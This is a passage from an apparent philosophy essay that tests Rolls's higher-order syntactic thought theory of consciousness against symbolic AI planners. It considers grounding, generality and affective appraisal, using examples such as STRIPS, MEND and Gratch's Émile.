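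An engineer could give the rock-collecting robot similar detectors. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn the detectors from examples, and he allows that some may be innate, so it is hard to see why a detector written by a programmer shouldn't count. In 1990 he proposed testing whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A robot with symbols only for rocks, its hand and a few obstacles might pass.

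Harnad requires much more than this. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to a critic, he says that a robot must be able to recognise, handle and talk about objects in a way indistinguishable from a human being. *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* places this standard on a scale. The lowest level consists of toy models, which reproduce an arbitrary fragment of what people can do. The next is systems that could pass as a human pen pal, followed by robots that could also do everything we do with objects. Systems at the top level would also match the inside of the brain. Every planner discussed so far would be a toy. Harnad applies a similar standard to ChatGPT in *Vector Grounding?*, where he says that a language model would have "a shot at it" if it were also a robot that could learn to recognise and handle things, at or near human scale.

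One reason to set the standard so high is that small successes can mislead. Harnad describes programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly but turn out to lack a basic fact, such as that a telephone doesn't disappear when someone hangs up and leaves the room. He doubts that such programs know anything. This is a good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations. But human-level ability can't be necessary for meaning, because a two-year-old would fail the test and the word "ball" surely means something to her. The standard makes more sense as a demand for strong evidence.

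Meeting Harnad's requirement for grounding still wouldn't show that a robot feels. Harnad said in 1990 that passing his tests was "no guarantee" of subjective meaning. In an online discussion, Harnad (2011) added that passing the robotic test doesn't by definition entail understanding. So if Rolls borrowed Harnad's version of grounding, he would still have to explain why grounded plan correction feels like something.

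### Goals that come from genes

Rolls's main answer starts from the emotional system, which pursues the goals that genes specify. In humans, a reasoning system also controls the body, and if its goals were unrelated, the two systems would often produce inconsistent actions. A hungry man's emotional system might take him to the kitchen while his reasoning system, which had no goal of eating, sent him back to finish sorting his books. Such a creature would do badly in evolution, so Rolls concludes that the reasoning system must include the emotional system's goals among its own. He thinks these shared goals anchor its symbols to the world.

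The two systems can still disagree. Rolls gives the example of a pregnant woman who would like to escape a cruel mate but knows she might not survive alone in the jungle. Her reasoning system would usefully suppress signs of her displeasure. He also allows the reasoning system to add its own goals, as long as they fit the same general design.

This plausibly explains why reasoning animals care about food and pain, but it explains less well how symbols get their meaning. Wanting food may help to connect the thought of food to food, but it is harder to see how it connects other thoughts to doors or Tuesdays. The explanation also doesn't show that a system needs genes. An engineer could give a robot a reflex that sends it to a charger when its battery runs low, and a planner that has a charged battery as one of its goals. The reflex and the planner would then act consistently, which is all that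 Rolls's argument requires.

To exclude this robot, Rolls would have to say that where a goal comes from matters, as well as what it does. We can test that idea by supposing that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the matter into an exact physical copy of Carl as he was when he found no key under the mat. It has to be a coincidence because a deliberate copy might inherit Carl's evolutionary history, much as a photocopy inherits its text from the original. The duplicate is hungry, thinks about the failed plan, and guesses that the landlord forgot the key. We can then ask whether his foot would hurt if he kicked the door in frustration.

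Most people would probably say yes, but some philosophers have denied it. Donald Davidson, who made this kind of case famous in 1987, thought that the duplicate would have no thoughts, because his words and ideas had never been connected with anything. Fred Dretske accepted that he would have no experiences either. Dretske held that an experience represents the world, and that a state can represent something only if it has the function of doing so, which evolution normally provides. This view has the advantage of explaining how an experience can be mistaken. An experience can fail to represent what it is supposed to, just as a heart can fail to do what hearts evolved to do. But the view also implies that the duplicate's foot doesn't hurt, even though his body is exactly like Carl's.

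Rolls cannot easily deny that Carl's duplicate feels anything on the grounds that it has no evolutionary history. He says that a computer running a brain's computations might stay conscious for as long as it had power, and he doesn't mention any need for such a history. A defender could reply that the history of the copied brain counts as the computer's own. But Rolls also describes consciousness as an emergent property of processing that is happening at the same time, and the duplicate's processing is the same as Carl's. If Carl feels something, so should the duplicate. The argument from consistent goals therefore shows why an evolved history was useful, but not that feeling requires one.

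Requiring that goals have evolved might not exclude planners. Engineers could start with thousands of robots that had slightly different goals and repeatedly copy the ones that stayed charged and undamaged, making small random changes each time. After enough generations, the planners' goals would have a history of selection. But someone who was sure that the original robots felt nothing would have little reason to conclude from this history that the later ones felt something.

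### What is left for plan correction to explain

The different versions of grounding exclude very different sets of planners.

| What grounding requires | Planners it excludes | What could still qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the real world, now or in the past | HACKER, CHEF | Shakey; a completed MEND robot |
| The ability to relate steps to a goal | Programs that only run through fixed steps | A completed MEND robot |
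| Causal powers like a brain's (Searle) | Every planner, considered as a program | A machine with the right physical powers, whatever its program |
| Human-level ability with objects and words (Harnad) | Every planner discussed so far | A planner within a robot that could do all that people do |
| Goals with an evolutionary history | Planners whose goals come from programmers | A planner whose goals evolved by artificial selection |

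The first two versions leave HOST theory's explanation intact, because plan correction still separates a conscious system from one that merely acts in the world. But neither version excludes the completed MEND robot, so they can't protect the theory from the argument.

One of Rolls's examples might show that feeling requires both grounding and plan correction. He says that people can have ritual conversations, such as ones about the weather, with proper syntax and correctly grounded words but without consciousness. This would be grounding without correction or feeling. But the people talking are awake and can feel the rain on their faces. The example shows at most that a person can talk without being conscious of the talking, and it gives little evidence about whether a grounded system that never corrected a plan would feel anything.

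Plan correction has no obvious role in Searle's version. He finds it natural to credit dogs with mental states, partly because this makes sense of their behaviour and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. If the physical powers of that stuff produce feeling, a dog can feel without ever having corrected a plan.

Harnad's version raises a different difficulty. To pass his test, a robot must have all our abilities, including the ability to correct its plans. But it must also be able to recognise horses, tie knots and gossip, and nothing in the test singles out plan correction as the ability that matters. If Rolls needed the whole range of human abilities to exclude planners, his own complaint about global workspace theories would apply to his theory too.

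Even simple animals have evolved goals, so if an evolutionary history were enough for feeling without plan correction, Rolls would have to give up his view that much animal behaviour may be unfelt. He could require both an evolutionary history and plan correction. But then Carl's duplicate, who has no evolutionary history, would feel nothing even though he corrects his plan as well as Carl does. Rolls would have to explain why the same computation produces feeling in Carl but not in his duplicate.

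## Whether planners are too narrow or too simple

A robot that only collects rocks seems unlikely to have feelings, even if its symbols really refer to rocks. It can do only one kind of task and has few symbols. A defender of HOST theory might therefore say that correcting a plan produces feeling only in a system that is general enough.

The objection that planners are too narrow or too simple to be conscious could mean that a conscious system must be able to plan for a wide range of problems, use symbols that carry a lot of information, or be large with closely connected parts. A system can have one of these features without the others. A chess program may have a huge memory but plan only chess moves. A planner that accepts almost any problem can run on an old laptop.

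### The range of problems

STRIPS has no built-in knowledge of boxes or doors. To make it plan deliveries by train, a programmer would only have to describe trains, parcels and stations in its notation. Researchers call such a program a domain-independent planner. Many later planners share a notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language, so the same program can plan a delivery round or a robot's movements without any change to its code.

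A domain-independent planner still can't use a fact that nobody has put into its description of the problem. Carl, locked out of the flat, may notice that the bathroom window is open and climb in, although the window had nothing to do with his plan. A planner could find this solution only if its description already included the window and the action of climbing through it. It also wouldn't detect that its goal no longer made sense because the cat was sitting outside on the wall. Another program could write new descriptions for the planner, but that program would then be doing what the planner can't.

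This makes planners far less capable than people, but it isn't clear why it should stop them from feeling. A domain-independent planner tracing a failed grasp to a bad measurement would go through the same steps if an engineer had earlier removed its ability to read any description except the one about rocks. Rolls connects feeling with a computation happening at the time, so it shouldn't matter which other problems the planner could have solved. A functionalist may object that a mental state depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances. That is reasonable, but a cook whose brain injury left her able to plan only meals would presumably still be annoyed when the sauce burned.

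Rolls comes closest to excluding a planner for being too narrow in a remark about honey bees. He allows that a bee's dance, which tells other bees where food is, may reflect a sort of planning, but says the bee's manipulation of symbols is not "arbitrary". A bee can't rearrange the parts of its dance to describe a locked door. STRIPS can put any suitable object into any of its operators and combine them in any order that their preconditions allow, so it does much better than the bee by this standard.

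### How much the symbols carry

Rolls has a stricter requirement for what symbols contain. He wants them to include every detail that can affect the reasoning, even how light a touch was. How much detail that takes depends on the reasoning. If the robot only has to put a rock in a box, the rock's size and position may be all that matters, and a planner with two or three facts about the rock would meet the requirement. Where the strength of a touch matters, a pressure sensor can supply it as a number, perhaps more precisely than a person could judge it.

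One could answer that a real grasp can be affected by much more than size and position, since the rock may be wet or crumble when the fingers close. But if a system must represent everything that could make its plan fail, people don't meet the condition either. Carl's plan could fail because the landlord has the flu, and Carl doesn't know whether the landlord is sick. If the system only has to represent what its reasoning uses, every planner meets the condition automatically.

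Rolls also says that symbols must carry "a great deal of information", including the quality and intensity of sensations and emotional states. This is an absolute standard, and a planner with three facts about a rock clearly fails it. His evidence is about how closely experience matches the brain's representations. When researchers recorded from neurons in the taste areas of macaques, the similarities between the neurons' responses to different tastes very closely matched people's ratings of how similar the tastes seemed. Rolls thinks this is no accident, because reasoning about food would be useless if the symbols didn't correspond to the food.

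This evidence helps explain why sugar tastes more like one thing than another, but it doesn't show that a system with poorer symbols has no experience. Someone who can't tell red from green has less information about colour, yet we conclude that she still experiences colour, but differently. Similarly, a planner with very sparse symbols might have very sparse feelings.

Rolls's own example of consciously correcting his mental arithmetic makes it harder for him to defend a strict standard for how rich a planner's symbols must be, because the number 8 has no intensity or texture. He uses the example against Peter Carruthers, who limits the content of consciousness to finely graded information such as an exact shade of red. Rolls replies that distinct categories, such as numbers or the difference between a banana and an apple, can be conscious too. If so, the symbols in a felt correction don't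 need to be rich. He could still say that the person doing the sum has rich symbols for other things, but then the rest of the system is what matters.

### The small network argument

Many people think the rest of the system matters, because a brain has billions of neurons and a planner may have only a few pages of code. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) examined this idea in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, using a reductio much like the argument from planners. They took several processes that scientists had proposed as the basis of consciousness and, for each, described a tiny network that has the process but that nobody would want to call conscious.

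| If this is enough for consciousness | Then this is conscious |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals travel back as well as forwards | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Three connected neurons |
| A stable "resonance" after neurons compete | Seven neurons: three that compete, three that supply input and one that controls the process |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as two neurons |

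They then asked whether requiring an extra ingredient would exclude these networks. Requiring attention would not, because adding it takes only one more input from another small group of neurons. Requiring cognition doesn't help either, since a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do. Size alone isn't enough, because there is no obvious reason to expect more consciousness in a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, than in a line of three. They also described a network of nine neurons, in three weakly connected clusters, that scores highly on a measure of complexity proposed in 1998, so requiring complexity may not exclude small networks either.

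Herzog and colleagues conclude that such features may be necessary for consciousness but aren't sufficient. They say similar considerations apply to several theories they haven't discussed in detail, including an early version of Rolls's. This is the closest published argument to the one from planners, but they only mention Rolls's theory and don't describe a small network that corrects its own plans.

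Such a network would have to be bigger than theirs, because two neurons can't store several steps, distinguish "A pushes B" from "B pushes A", and trace a failure back to its source. In Rolls's model of how the brain might handle syntax, each role in a sentence has its own patch of cortex, two or three millimetres across. Each main neuron has about 10,000 connections from its neighbours, which allows the patch to store about 10,000 items, roughly a typical person's vocabulary. But a robot that deals only with rocks might need just twenty words, so it could use much smaller patches.

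A symbolic planner can therefore replace the small network in an argument against HOST theory. Calling a planner conscious is less obviously absurd than calling two neurons conscious, because finding the weak step in a plan is a real intellectual achievement. But HOST theory specifies its required process in much more detail than "recurrence" or "synchrony", and a program that implements all of that detail is harder to dismiss as a caricature.

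### Concepts and general reasoning

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) developed the small network argument into one of four tests, which they applied to thirteen theories. They think higher-order theories face a dilemma. If a higher-order thought is just one stage of processing that represents another, "any 2-stage computer program is conscious". If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, we can't use the theory to determine which systems other than humans have them.

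HOST theory avoids the first result because Rolls rejects simple monitoring and requires syntax and plans composed for one occasion. But the more precisely he states these conditions, the easier it is to see how a program could meet them. His condition that the system must understand what it is trying to do is vague enough to exclude planners, but that vagueness also makes it no help in deciding whether an octopus or a new robot is conscious.

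In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau reply on behalf of two higher-order theories. They say that Rosenthal's theory requires a system that can represent concepts, and they doubt that small networks can do this, although they acknowledge that the answer depends on what concepts are. On their own theory, the brain monitors its sensory activity to distinguish what comes from the outside world from what it generated itself, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, they say, this monitor must send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions.

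Their reply works well against a network of a few neurons, but less well against a planner, which already reasons with symbols for rooms, boxes and actions. MEND's diagnosis also changed what the program represented as true about the rock and what the robot did next, so MEND had a small version of the connection that Michel and Lau require. They would presumably object, correctly, that MEND's system for forming beliefs wasn't general, but they don't say how general such a system has to be. They accept that an artificial system could be conscious in principle, but add that it might need hardware so much like a nervous system that it would essentially be biological.

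Other critics objected to the tests themselves. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) argues that most of the tests aren't neutral between theories, because they assume that what matters is whether two systems perform the same function. Rolls can't easily use this objection, since he is a functionalist. Doerig and colleagues, in their 2021 response to commentaries, reported general agreement on only one point, that a theory should be able to contrast conscious processing with an unconscious alternative.

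### How general is general enough?

Rolls's objection to global workspace theories shows the problem with a vague requirement of generality. He accepts that when people report being conscious of something, their brain activity tends to be more widespread and often includes the prefrontal cortex. But the driver absorbed in conversation also uses much of her brain to steer. A global workspace theorist must say this processing wasn't global enough, and Rolls asks how much more global it would have to be. He also finds it odd that all-or-none consciousness should depend on something that increases gradually.

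If he now required a planner to be general enough, we could ask him the same question. Suppose feeling required the ability to plan for a hundred kinds of problem. A planner that could handle ninety-nine would feel nothing until someone gave it a description of one more, such as making tea.

A gradual increase can have a sudden effect, as when a match gets hot enough to light. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene includes such a threshold in his account of global workspace theory. He says that a pattern of brain activity must "ignite" a set of tightly connected areas before it becomes conscious. Generality would need a similar threshold. A program that can solve only the problems built into it differs fairly sharply from one that accepts any problem written in its notation, but domain-independent planners are already the second kind.

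A size threshold may also exclude some people. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a brain scan of a patient with a greatly reduced volume of brain tissue who, they say, lives a normal life and is as conscious as anyone else. Brain volume isn't the same as the number of neurons, so the scan doesn't refute every threshold, but it shows how easily one could be set too high. Rolls's explanation of why consciousness is unified also fits badly with a size requirement, because it implies that the system he credits with feeling has limited capacity, even in a large brain. He says the brain finds it hard to keep track of more than a few relations between symbols at once, so it can run only one stream of symbolic thought.

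The version that requires close connections between the parts may be the most plausible, since a person's failed plan affects her mood, her memory and what she says next. But the more widely the result of a correction must spread before anyone feels it, the more HOST theory resembles a global workspace theory. It would then need the measure that Rolls says his rivals lack.

### Generality as evidence

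An assessment can take generality into account without using a threshold. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, which *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long 2023) summarised for philosophers. The report derived fourteen "indicator properties" from five groups of theories, including global workspace and higher-order theories. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), it concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but found no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

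Two of the indicators closely match what Michel and Lau require. One is metacognitive monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise. The other is a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which tends to update its beliefs based on that monitoring. In the journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and their colleagues describe indicators as a way to "inform credences", meaning that they should change how likely we think a system is to be conscious. They don't say that a system with these properties must be conscious.

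For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain robot feels anything. She then learns that it monitors its own perceptions, which she judges three times as likely in a conscious robot as in an unconscious one. Her estimate should rise to just under 3 per cent. She doesn't have to decide how much monitoring is enough, because she can treat crude monitoring as weaker evidence than sophisticated monitoring.

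On this approach, MEND's ability to treat a rock's recorded position as possibly wrong might be very weak evidence of feeling, and its narrowness would be a reason to keep the estimate low. But Rolls makes the stronger claim that a system which meets his conditions would prima facie be conscious, so he can't exclude a planner that meets them just by pointing out that it lacks other indicators.

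## Whether adding affective states excludes planners

HOST theory could also require that the plans a system corrects involve affective states, which register something as good or bad for the system. Carl minds when there is no key under the mat, because he is cold and the cat is hungry, but missing its rock is not bad for the rock-collecting robot, however often it happens. Many people would give this difference as their reason for thinking that the robot feels nothing.

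An affective state is more than a goal. STRIPS had goals, but each was only a statement for the program to make true, and a box left in the wrong room was not bad for Shakey. Requiring affective states therefore seems to exclude every planner discussed so far. But the requirement leaves open whether the system has to feel those states, and most of its problems come from that ambiguity.

### Emotion without feeling

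Rolls thinks a machine could have a good deal of emotion, in his sense of the word, without feeling any. He lists nine functions of emotion, which include changing the heart rate, motivating action, keeping a creature working towards a goal for minutes at a time, showing others what it is likely to do, and affecting what it remembers. He says engineers might build a computer that performed all nine, and that we "might not want to ascribe emotional feelings" to it.

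He says the same about a closer copy of the brain. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to food according to how rewarding it is at the moment. Engineers could in principle simulate every stage of this processing, from the sight, smell and taste of food to its value, but he thinks we would probably still not say the simulation found anything pleasant.

Suppose an engineer connects such a computer to the rock-collecting robot. A defender of the affective condition thinks the robot felt nothing before, because it had no affect, and Rolls gives her reason to think the emotional computer felt nothing either. She has to explain why connecting them should produce feeling. Perhaps feeling needs both systems, as a petrol fire needs both petrol and oxygen, but she would still have to explain why, as chemists can for the fire.

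Rolls does explain how emotions come to be felt, but his explanation doesn't help her. In his account, hunger or fear becomes conscious by entering a system of higher-order thought that is already "conscious by its nature". A robot that met his other conditions would therefore have been conscious before the engineer connected the emotional computer, which would only have given it more to feel.

### From a threatened plan to fear

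The condition would still protect HOST theory if symbolic planners couldn't have affective states. *Émile* (Gratch, 2000) describes a program that suggests they can. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, wanted the characters in training simulations to react to events as people do. He doesn't claim that the characters feel anything.

Émile represents a character's plans with STRIPS operators and the causal links between them. It then appraises those plans by working out how they affect the character's goals. Earlier programs appraised events directly, using rules about a particular subject, such as how a Northwestern football fan reacts to a touchdown in the last seconds. In Émile, an event matters only if it changes a plan's prospects. A character's emotions can therefore change as it thinks, even if nothing happens in the world around it. For example,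 its fear gives way to hope when it finds a way to achieve a goal it had no plan for.

Gratch demonstrates Émile with two characters who share a car. Jack plans to drive to a shop and buy a lottery ticket, but Steve announces that he is driving to the beach to surf. Jack's plan requires the car to stay at home until he leaves, and the planner detects that Steve's trip would violate this condition. Émile therefore replaces Jack's hope with fear. It also makes Jack angry with Steve, because its one rule of good behaviour is that nobody should introduce threats into someone else's plans.

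The strength of these emotions depends on how important the subgoal is and how likely Jack is to achieve it. A subgoal gets its importance from the goals it serves, and it is more important if Jack would struggle to achieve it another way. Émile calculates the strength of hope by multiplying the subgoal's importance by the chance of success. For fear, it uses the chance of failure instead, and for anger, the chance that the other character will carry out the threat.

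Suppose, using numbers that are not Gratch's, that each of Jack's subgoals has an importance of 10. Jack first thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the car will be there when he needs it. After Steve's announcement, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Steve will take the car, and only a 20 per cent chance that it will be back in time if he does. Jack's overall chance of having the car falls to 34 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2).

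| Stage | Subgoal | Chance of success | Emotion and its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Steve speaks | Having the car at home | 0.90 | Hope 9 |
| After Steve speaks | Having the car at home | 0.34 | Fear 6.6; anger 8 |
| After Jack finds a bus | Getting to the shop | 0.80 | Hope 8 |

The last row shows how the emotion could lead to a new plan. Gratch suggests directing the planner to whichever part of the plan produces the most intense appraisals, which here is the car. If Jack has an operator for catching a bus, the planner can use that instead. His plan then no longer depends on the car, so the reason for his fear and anger disappears, and the emotions fade more gradually. In Gratch's own demonstration, Jack, who has a conscientious personality, tries to negotiate instead. Steve is rude and drives off, and Jack announces in an angry voice that he wants to kill his roommate.

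Gratch and Stacy Marsella later developed a program called EMA, which also models coping, meaning what a character does in response to an emotion. A character in Jack's position might look for another plan or come to care less about the lottery ticket. The emotion can therefore change the character's goals as well as its plans.

Émile comes quite close to what HOST theory describes, because it locates a weak link in a plan, in this case before the link breaks. Jack is a poor candidate for consciousness, because he exists only in a simulation, he and Steve exchange plans as symbols, and each receives the other's facial expression as a ready-made statement. But an engineer could add Émile's appraisals to the rock-collecting robot. When its hand hit the rock, its estimate of success would fall, its fear would rise, and the program would focus on finding what had gone wrong with the grasp.

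### Is it fear or a number called fear?

To a functionalist, the robot's number labelled "fear" matters because it rises when a plan is in danger and changes what the planner does next. The label itself adds nothing, and the robot would behave in the same way if Gratch had called the number Q. Rolls (2015), in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, a reply to commentators, also accepts that his theory of emotion is close to appraisal theories, since deciding whether something is a reward or a punisher is itself an appraisal. He therefore has little basis for dismissing Émile's appraisals as the wrong sort of thing.

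A better objection is that nothing is bad *for* Jack. His program runs just as well whether or not he buys a ticket, and a programmer typed in the number that makes the ticket important. Carl differs from Jack in this respect, but it is less clear that he differs from every possible robot. An engineer could tie the robot's appraisals to its battery and to damage to its arm. Things could then go badly for it, at least in the sense that they go badly for a plant without water.

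### If the fear is unfelt, and if it is felt

If affective states need not be felt, a planner can have them, and the critic can repeat her argument with the improved robot. Her case doesn't depend on Émile being a good model of emotion. Émile covers only a few of the nine functions on Rolls's list, and its published version produces just five emotions. But Rolls thinks a computer might perform all nine functions, so he can't easily say that no machine could supply what Émile lacks.

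If affective states must already be felt, the condition excludes the robot, assuming the robot feels nothing. But HOST theory is supposed to explain how a system comes to have feelings, and it can't do that by requiring the system to have some already. At most, it could explain how a creature with a few simple feelings comes to have more complicated ones.

A defender might try to avoid both results by saying that fear starts out unfelt and becomes felt when the system takes it into account in correcting a plan. This isn't circular, and it is nearly what Rolls believes. But the robot also takes its fear into account, because the fear determines which part of the plan it works on. The defender could add that real fear involves a pounding heart and a rush of adrenaline. Gratch's model leaves room for bodily influences such as hunger, though, and a robot could have internal changes that play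 the same functional role. If she insists on actual hormones, she gives up functionalism.

One might doubt that unfelt emotions exist. If they don't, there is no real choice between felt and unfelt affect. Rolls cites patients with damage to the visual cortex who say they haven't seen a face, yet can identify its expression and react to it emotionally. This is good evidence that people can react emotionally without being aware of the cause, but weaker evidence that emotions can be unfelt. Rolls distinguishes automatic reactions, such as freezing, from emotional states, which can last for minutes and keep a creature working towards a goal. The patients' reactions were fast, so they may have been only automatic. A patient might also feel uneasy without knowing why.

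### Complaints about Rolls's account of emotion

Three commentaries from 2000, published with Korb and Nicholson's, suggest that the weakness lies in how Rolls understands emotion. DeLancey (2000), in *Affect programs, intentionality, and consciousness*, argues that Rolls's theory fails to explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and that "ironically it is emotions which make this most evident". Rolls's remarks about the emotional computer help to show why emotions are a problem for his theory. He still has to ask "what about the pleasure?" (2004), even though he can describe everything that pleasure does.

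Rolls's 2004 chapter gives a partial answer. He says that pleasure represents reward in the conscious system, and that behaviour would be inconsistent if the conscious and unconscious systems disagreed about what was rewarding. If sugar felt horrible to someone while the rest of her brain worked to get more of it, she would be in constant conflict with herself. This explains why rewards feel good rather than bad, if they feel like anything. It doesn't explain why they feel like anything at all, which is what DeLancey wanted to know.

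He also suggests that grief may be especially powerful in humans because they can plan ahead and understand how long the loss will last. A widow can foresee an empty chair at every future Christmas. Planning plausibly deepens her grief and gives her more to grieve, but a creature that could only miss someone from one moment to the next might still suffer.

DeLancey also says that rewards and punishers alone don't explain the basic emotions, and asks Rolls to clarify his account of intentionality, or what emotions are about. Émile handles intentionality rather well. Jack's fear is about the car and his anger is directed at Steve, because each comes from a particular link in a plan. If a defender of HOST theory required emotions to be about something, a planner would be one of the easier machines to give such emotions.

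Katz (2000), in *Emotion, representation, and consciousness*, finds a "behaviorist prejudice" in Rolls's definitions of emotion and in his speculation that only humans are conscious. Katz thinks reinforcement and causation aren't enough to define emotion or to explain how thoughts and actions are directed at things. Rolls later answered a similar challenge from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who wanted emotion research to start from feelings. Rolls replied that nobody is sure how to test for feelings in many animals, but experimenters can test what an animal will work for. He presented his definition as good enough for now and left open whether other animals are conscious. In 2004 he had already described himself as open-minded about whether animals have higher-order syntactic thoughts.

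This is a sensible defence of the definition as a research tool. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use emotion to exclude planners, because Rolls chose a definition that scientists could apply without knowing whether an animal feels anything. A machine can also meet such a definition without anyone knowing whether it feels anything.

Izard (2000), in *Reinforcement, emotion, and consciousness*, is more favourable. He praises Rolls's summary of the brain mechanisms of emotion but questions how Rolls explains what triggers emotions, how they evolved, and how people experience them. A defender who agreed with these critics could ask for a richer kind of emotion than Rolls's, but she would again have to choose whether the added richness lies in what emotions do or in how they feel.

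### No emotions, or no feelings at all

Even if planners can't have affective states, it follows only that they have no emotional feelings. The robot would never be disappointed about its rock, but it might still have some other feeling, such as a neutral awareness of where the rock is. One feeling of any kind is enough for the critic's argument, so the defender has to show that a planner without affect feels nothing at all.

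HOST theory supports only the weaker one. Rolls explains the look of red and the pleasure of a caress in the same way, by saying that both enter the system that corrects plans. His example is someone reasoning about the exact colouring of an antique to decide whether it is genuine. She is conscious of the colour because her reasoning may need it, whether or not she likes it. He also points out that touching a table produces a sensation, although for most people a table is neither a reward nor a punisher.

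Rolls's best example is taste. In monkeys, neurons in the primary taste cortex respond to a sweet taste whether or not the animal is hungry, but those in the secondary taste cortex gradually stop responding as it eats its fill. Similarly, when people have eaten enough pudding, another spoonful tastes just as sweet but is no longer pleasant, and may be unpleasant. Rolls infers that information about sweetness and information about pleasantness reach the higher-order system by different routes. Information about sweetness has to bypass the region that represents pleasantness, or the sweetness would fade as people filled up. So in his own account, a person can be conscious of a taste through a route that carries no information about whether it is good or bad.

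Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex seems to have a similar effect on pain. Patients can still recognise it as pain, but they lack the usual strong reaction to its unpleasantness. They have lost much of the affect but are still aware of something.

The defender could reply that all these people care about other things. The woman who has had enough pudding still wants to be warm, and a patient who doesn't mind pain may mind being late. None of them shows what it would be like, if anything, never to have cared about anything. That's a fair point, and evidence from ordinary human beings is unlikely to settle it. But the defender still has no reason, from within HOST theory, to think that consciousness depends on caring. Rolls's claim about gene-specified goals comes closest to providing one, but he uses it to explain how symbols refer to the world.

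She could adopt a theory in which feeling begins with caring, when things are good or bad for a creature in the right way, and the look of red and the taste of sugar depend on that. This might explain why the robot feels nothing, but plan correction would no longer be part of the explanation, just as it wasn't when the extra condition was a living brain.

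## Accepting the conclusion, weakening the theory or giving it up

If grounding, generality and affective states each either fail to exclude planners or leave plan correction with nothing to explain, a defender of HOST theory can accept that some planners feel, or claim less for plan correction. She can also require a machine to perform the same computation as a human being, or decide that correcting a plan and feeling something are separate matters.

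### Accepting that some planners feel

The American philosopher William Lycan's theory makes the conclusion fairly easy to accept. According to *Monitoring consciousness*, a University of Hong Kong course page, he defines consciousness as the working of internal attention mechanisms directed at a system's own psychological states. These mechanisms relay or coordinate information about the states. On this view, someone can have a pain that isn't conscious until she attends to it.

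Many things monitor themselves, though. A sewage system may have sensors and a light that shows whether it is working, and every modern computer keeps track of the programs it is running. Lycan can exclude the sewage system because it has no psychological states to monitor, but a planner is harder to exclude if its plans are thoughts. HKU suggests replying that consciousness comes in degrees and that computers have a little of it. Someone who accepts that a planner feels could then say it feels only very slightly.

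It isn't obvious that feeling has degrees of this kind. The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* points out that a person can be half awake, or barely make out a shape in the mist, but that being half awake is still definitely like something. Conscious Entities' *degrees of consciousness* (2019) reports that Lycan himself thinks whether consciousness has degrees depends on whether we mean basic perception, awareness of our own mental states, or phenomenal consciousness. HOST theory is about phenomenal consciousness, so showing that monitoring comes in degrees wouldn't settle whether feeling does.

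Since Rolls is inclined to think that consciousness is all or none, he can't soften the conclusion by saying that planners are only slightly conscious. His theory also suggests where consciousness might begin. The credit assignment problem arises only for plans with at least two steps, because when a one-step plan fails, there is no doubt about which step failed. A planner that met all his other conditions might therefore start to feel when it moved from one-step plans to slightly longer ones. It might feel very little, perhaps only that a rock wasn't where it should be, but it would be fully conscious.

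The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends accepting strange conclusions more generally, arguing that every well-developed theory of how minds fit into the world has consequences that most people find bizarre. He thinks that materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, probably implies that the United States is conscious, because its citizens together process information and respond to their surroundings in many of the ways a brain does. Dualists, who think minds are not physical, have to say which animals have immaterial minds and how those minds move bodies. If every theory has bizarre consequences, then bizarreness alone can't refute HOST theory.

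This is a good reason not to treat the argument from planners as decisive. But the same reason would protect a theory on which doorbells have feelings, so a defender still needs evidence that favours HOST theory over its rivals. Much of Rolls's own case also rests on what people find hard to conceive. If our sense of absurdity is a poor guide to whether planners are conscious, it is presumably a poor guide to the claims in his case too.

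Tomasik (2014), who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, asks why self-reflective algorithms should be so special, and why the operations they reflect on shouldn't matter morally in their own right. Someone who believes that the rock-collecting robot feels something while diagnosing a failed grasp has to explain why it felt nothing a second earlier, when it was moving its arm. She can't say that moving the arm obviously felt like nothing, because most people find it equally obvious that the diagnosis feels like nothing.

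### Necessary but not sufficient

A less drastic response is to say that the ability to correct plans is necessary for feeling but not sufficient. Medicine has many claims of this form. Nobody gets tuberculosis without the bacterium that causes it, yet most people who carry the bacterium never fall ill. Finding the bacterium was an important discovery even though it didn't explain why only some carriers get sick.

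Rolls already holds the first half of this view, since he says that phenomenal consciousness needs a particular kind of computation. Planners would no longer be a problem for him, and he could keep his suggestion that much animal behaviour occurs without feeling, because that suggestion depends on plan correction being necessary for feeling.

But his thought experiment doesn't help him here. If it is hard to imagine correcting one's thoughts without feeling, that suggests correction is enough for feeling, but it doesn't show that feeling needs correction. To show that, he has to rely on cases in which people process information without awareness. In one set of experiments he describes, people saw a face for 16 milliseconds, followed immediately by a masking pattern. They weren't conscious of the face but could still identify it more often than chance. In macaques, the same procedure made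 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, fire for about 30 milliseconds. When the mask was delayed by 20 milliseconds, the neurons fired for about 50 milliseconds, and people were more likely to see the face.

Rolls has a neat explanation for this higher threshold. If conscious thought is slow and handles one thing at a time, a false alarm is disruptive, so only a signal that is probably real should interrupt it. But a global workspace theorist can say that a signal below the threshold was too weak to spread through the brain. The results show that a face needs a stronger signal to be consciously seen, but not whether that signal has to reach a system for correcting plans.

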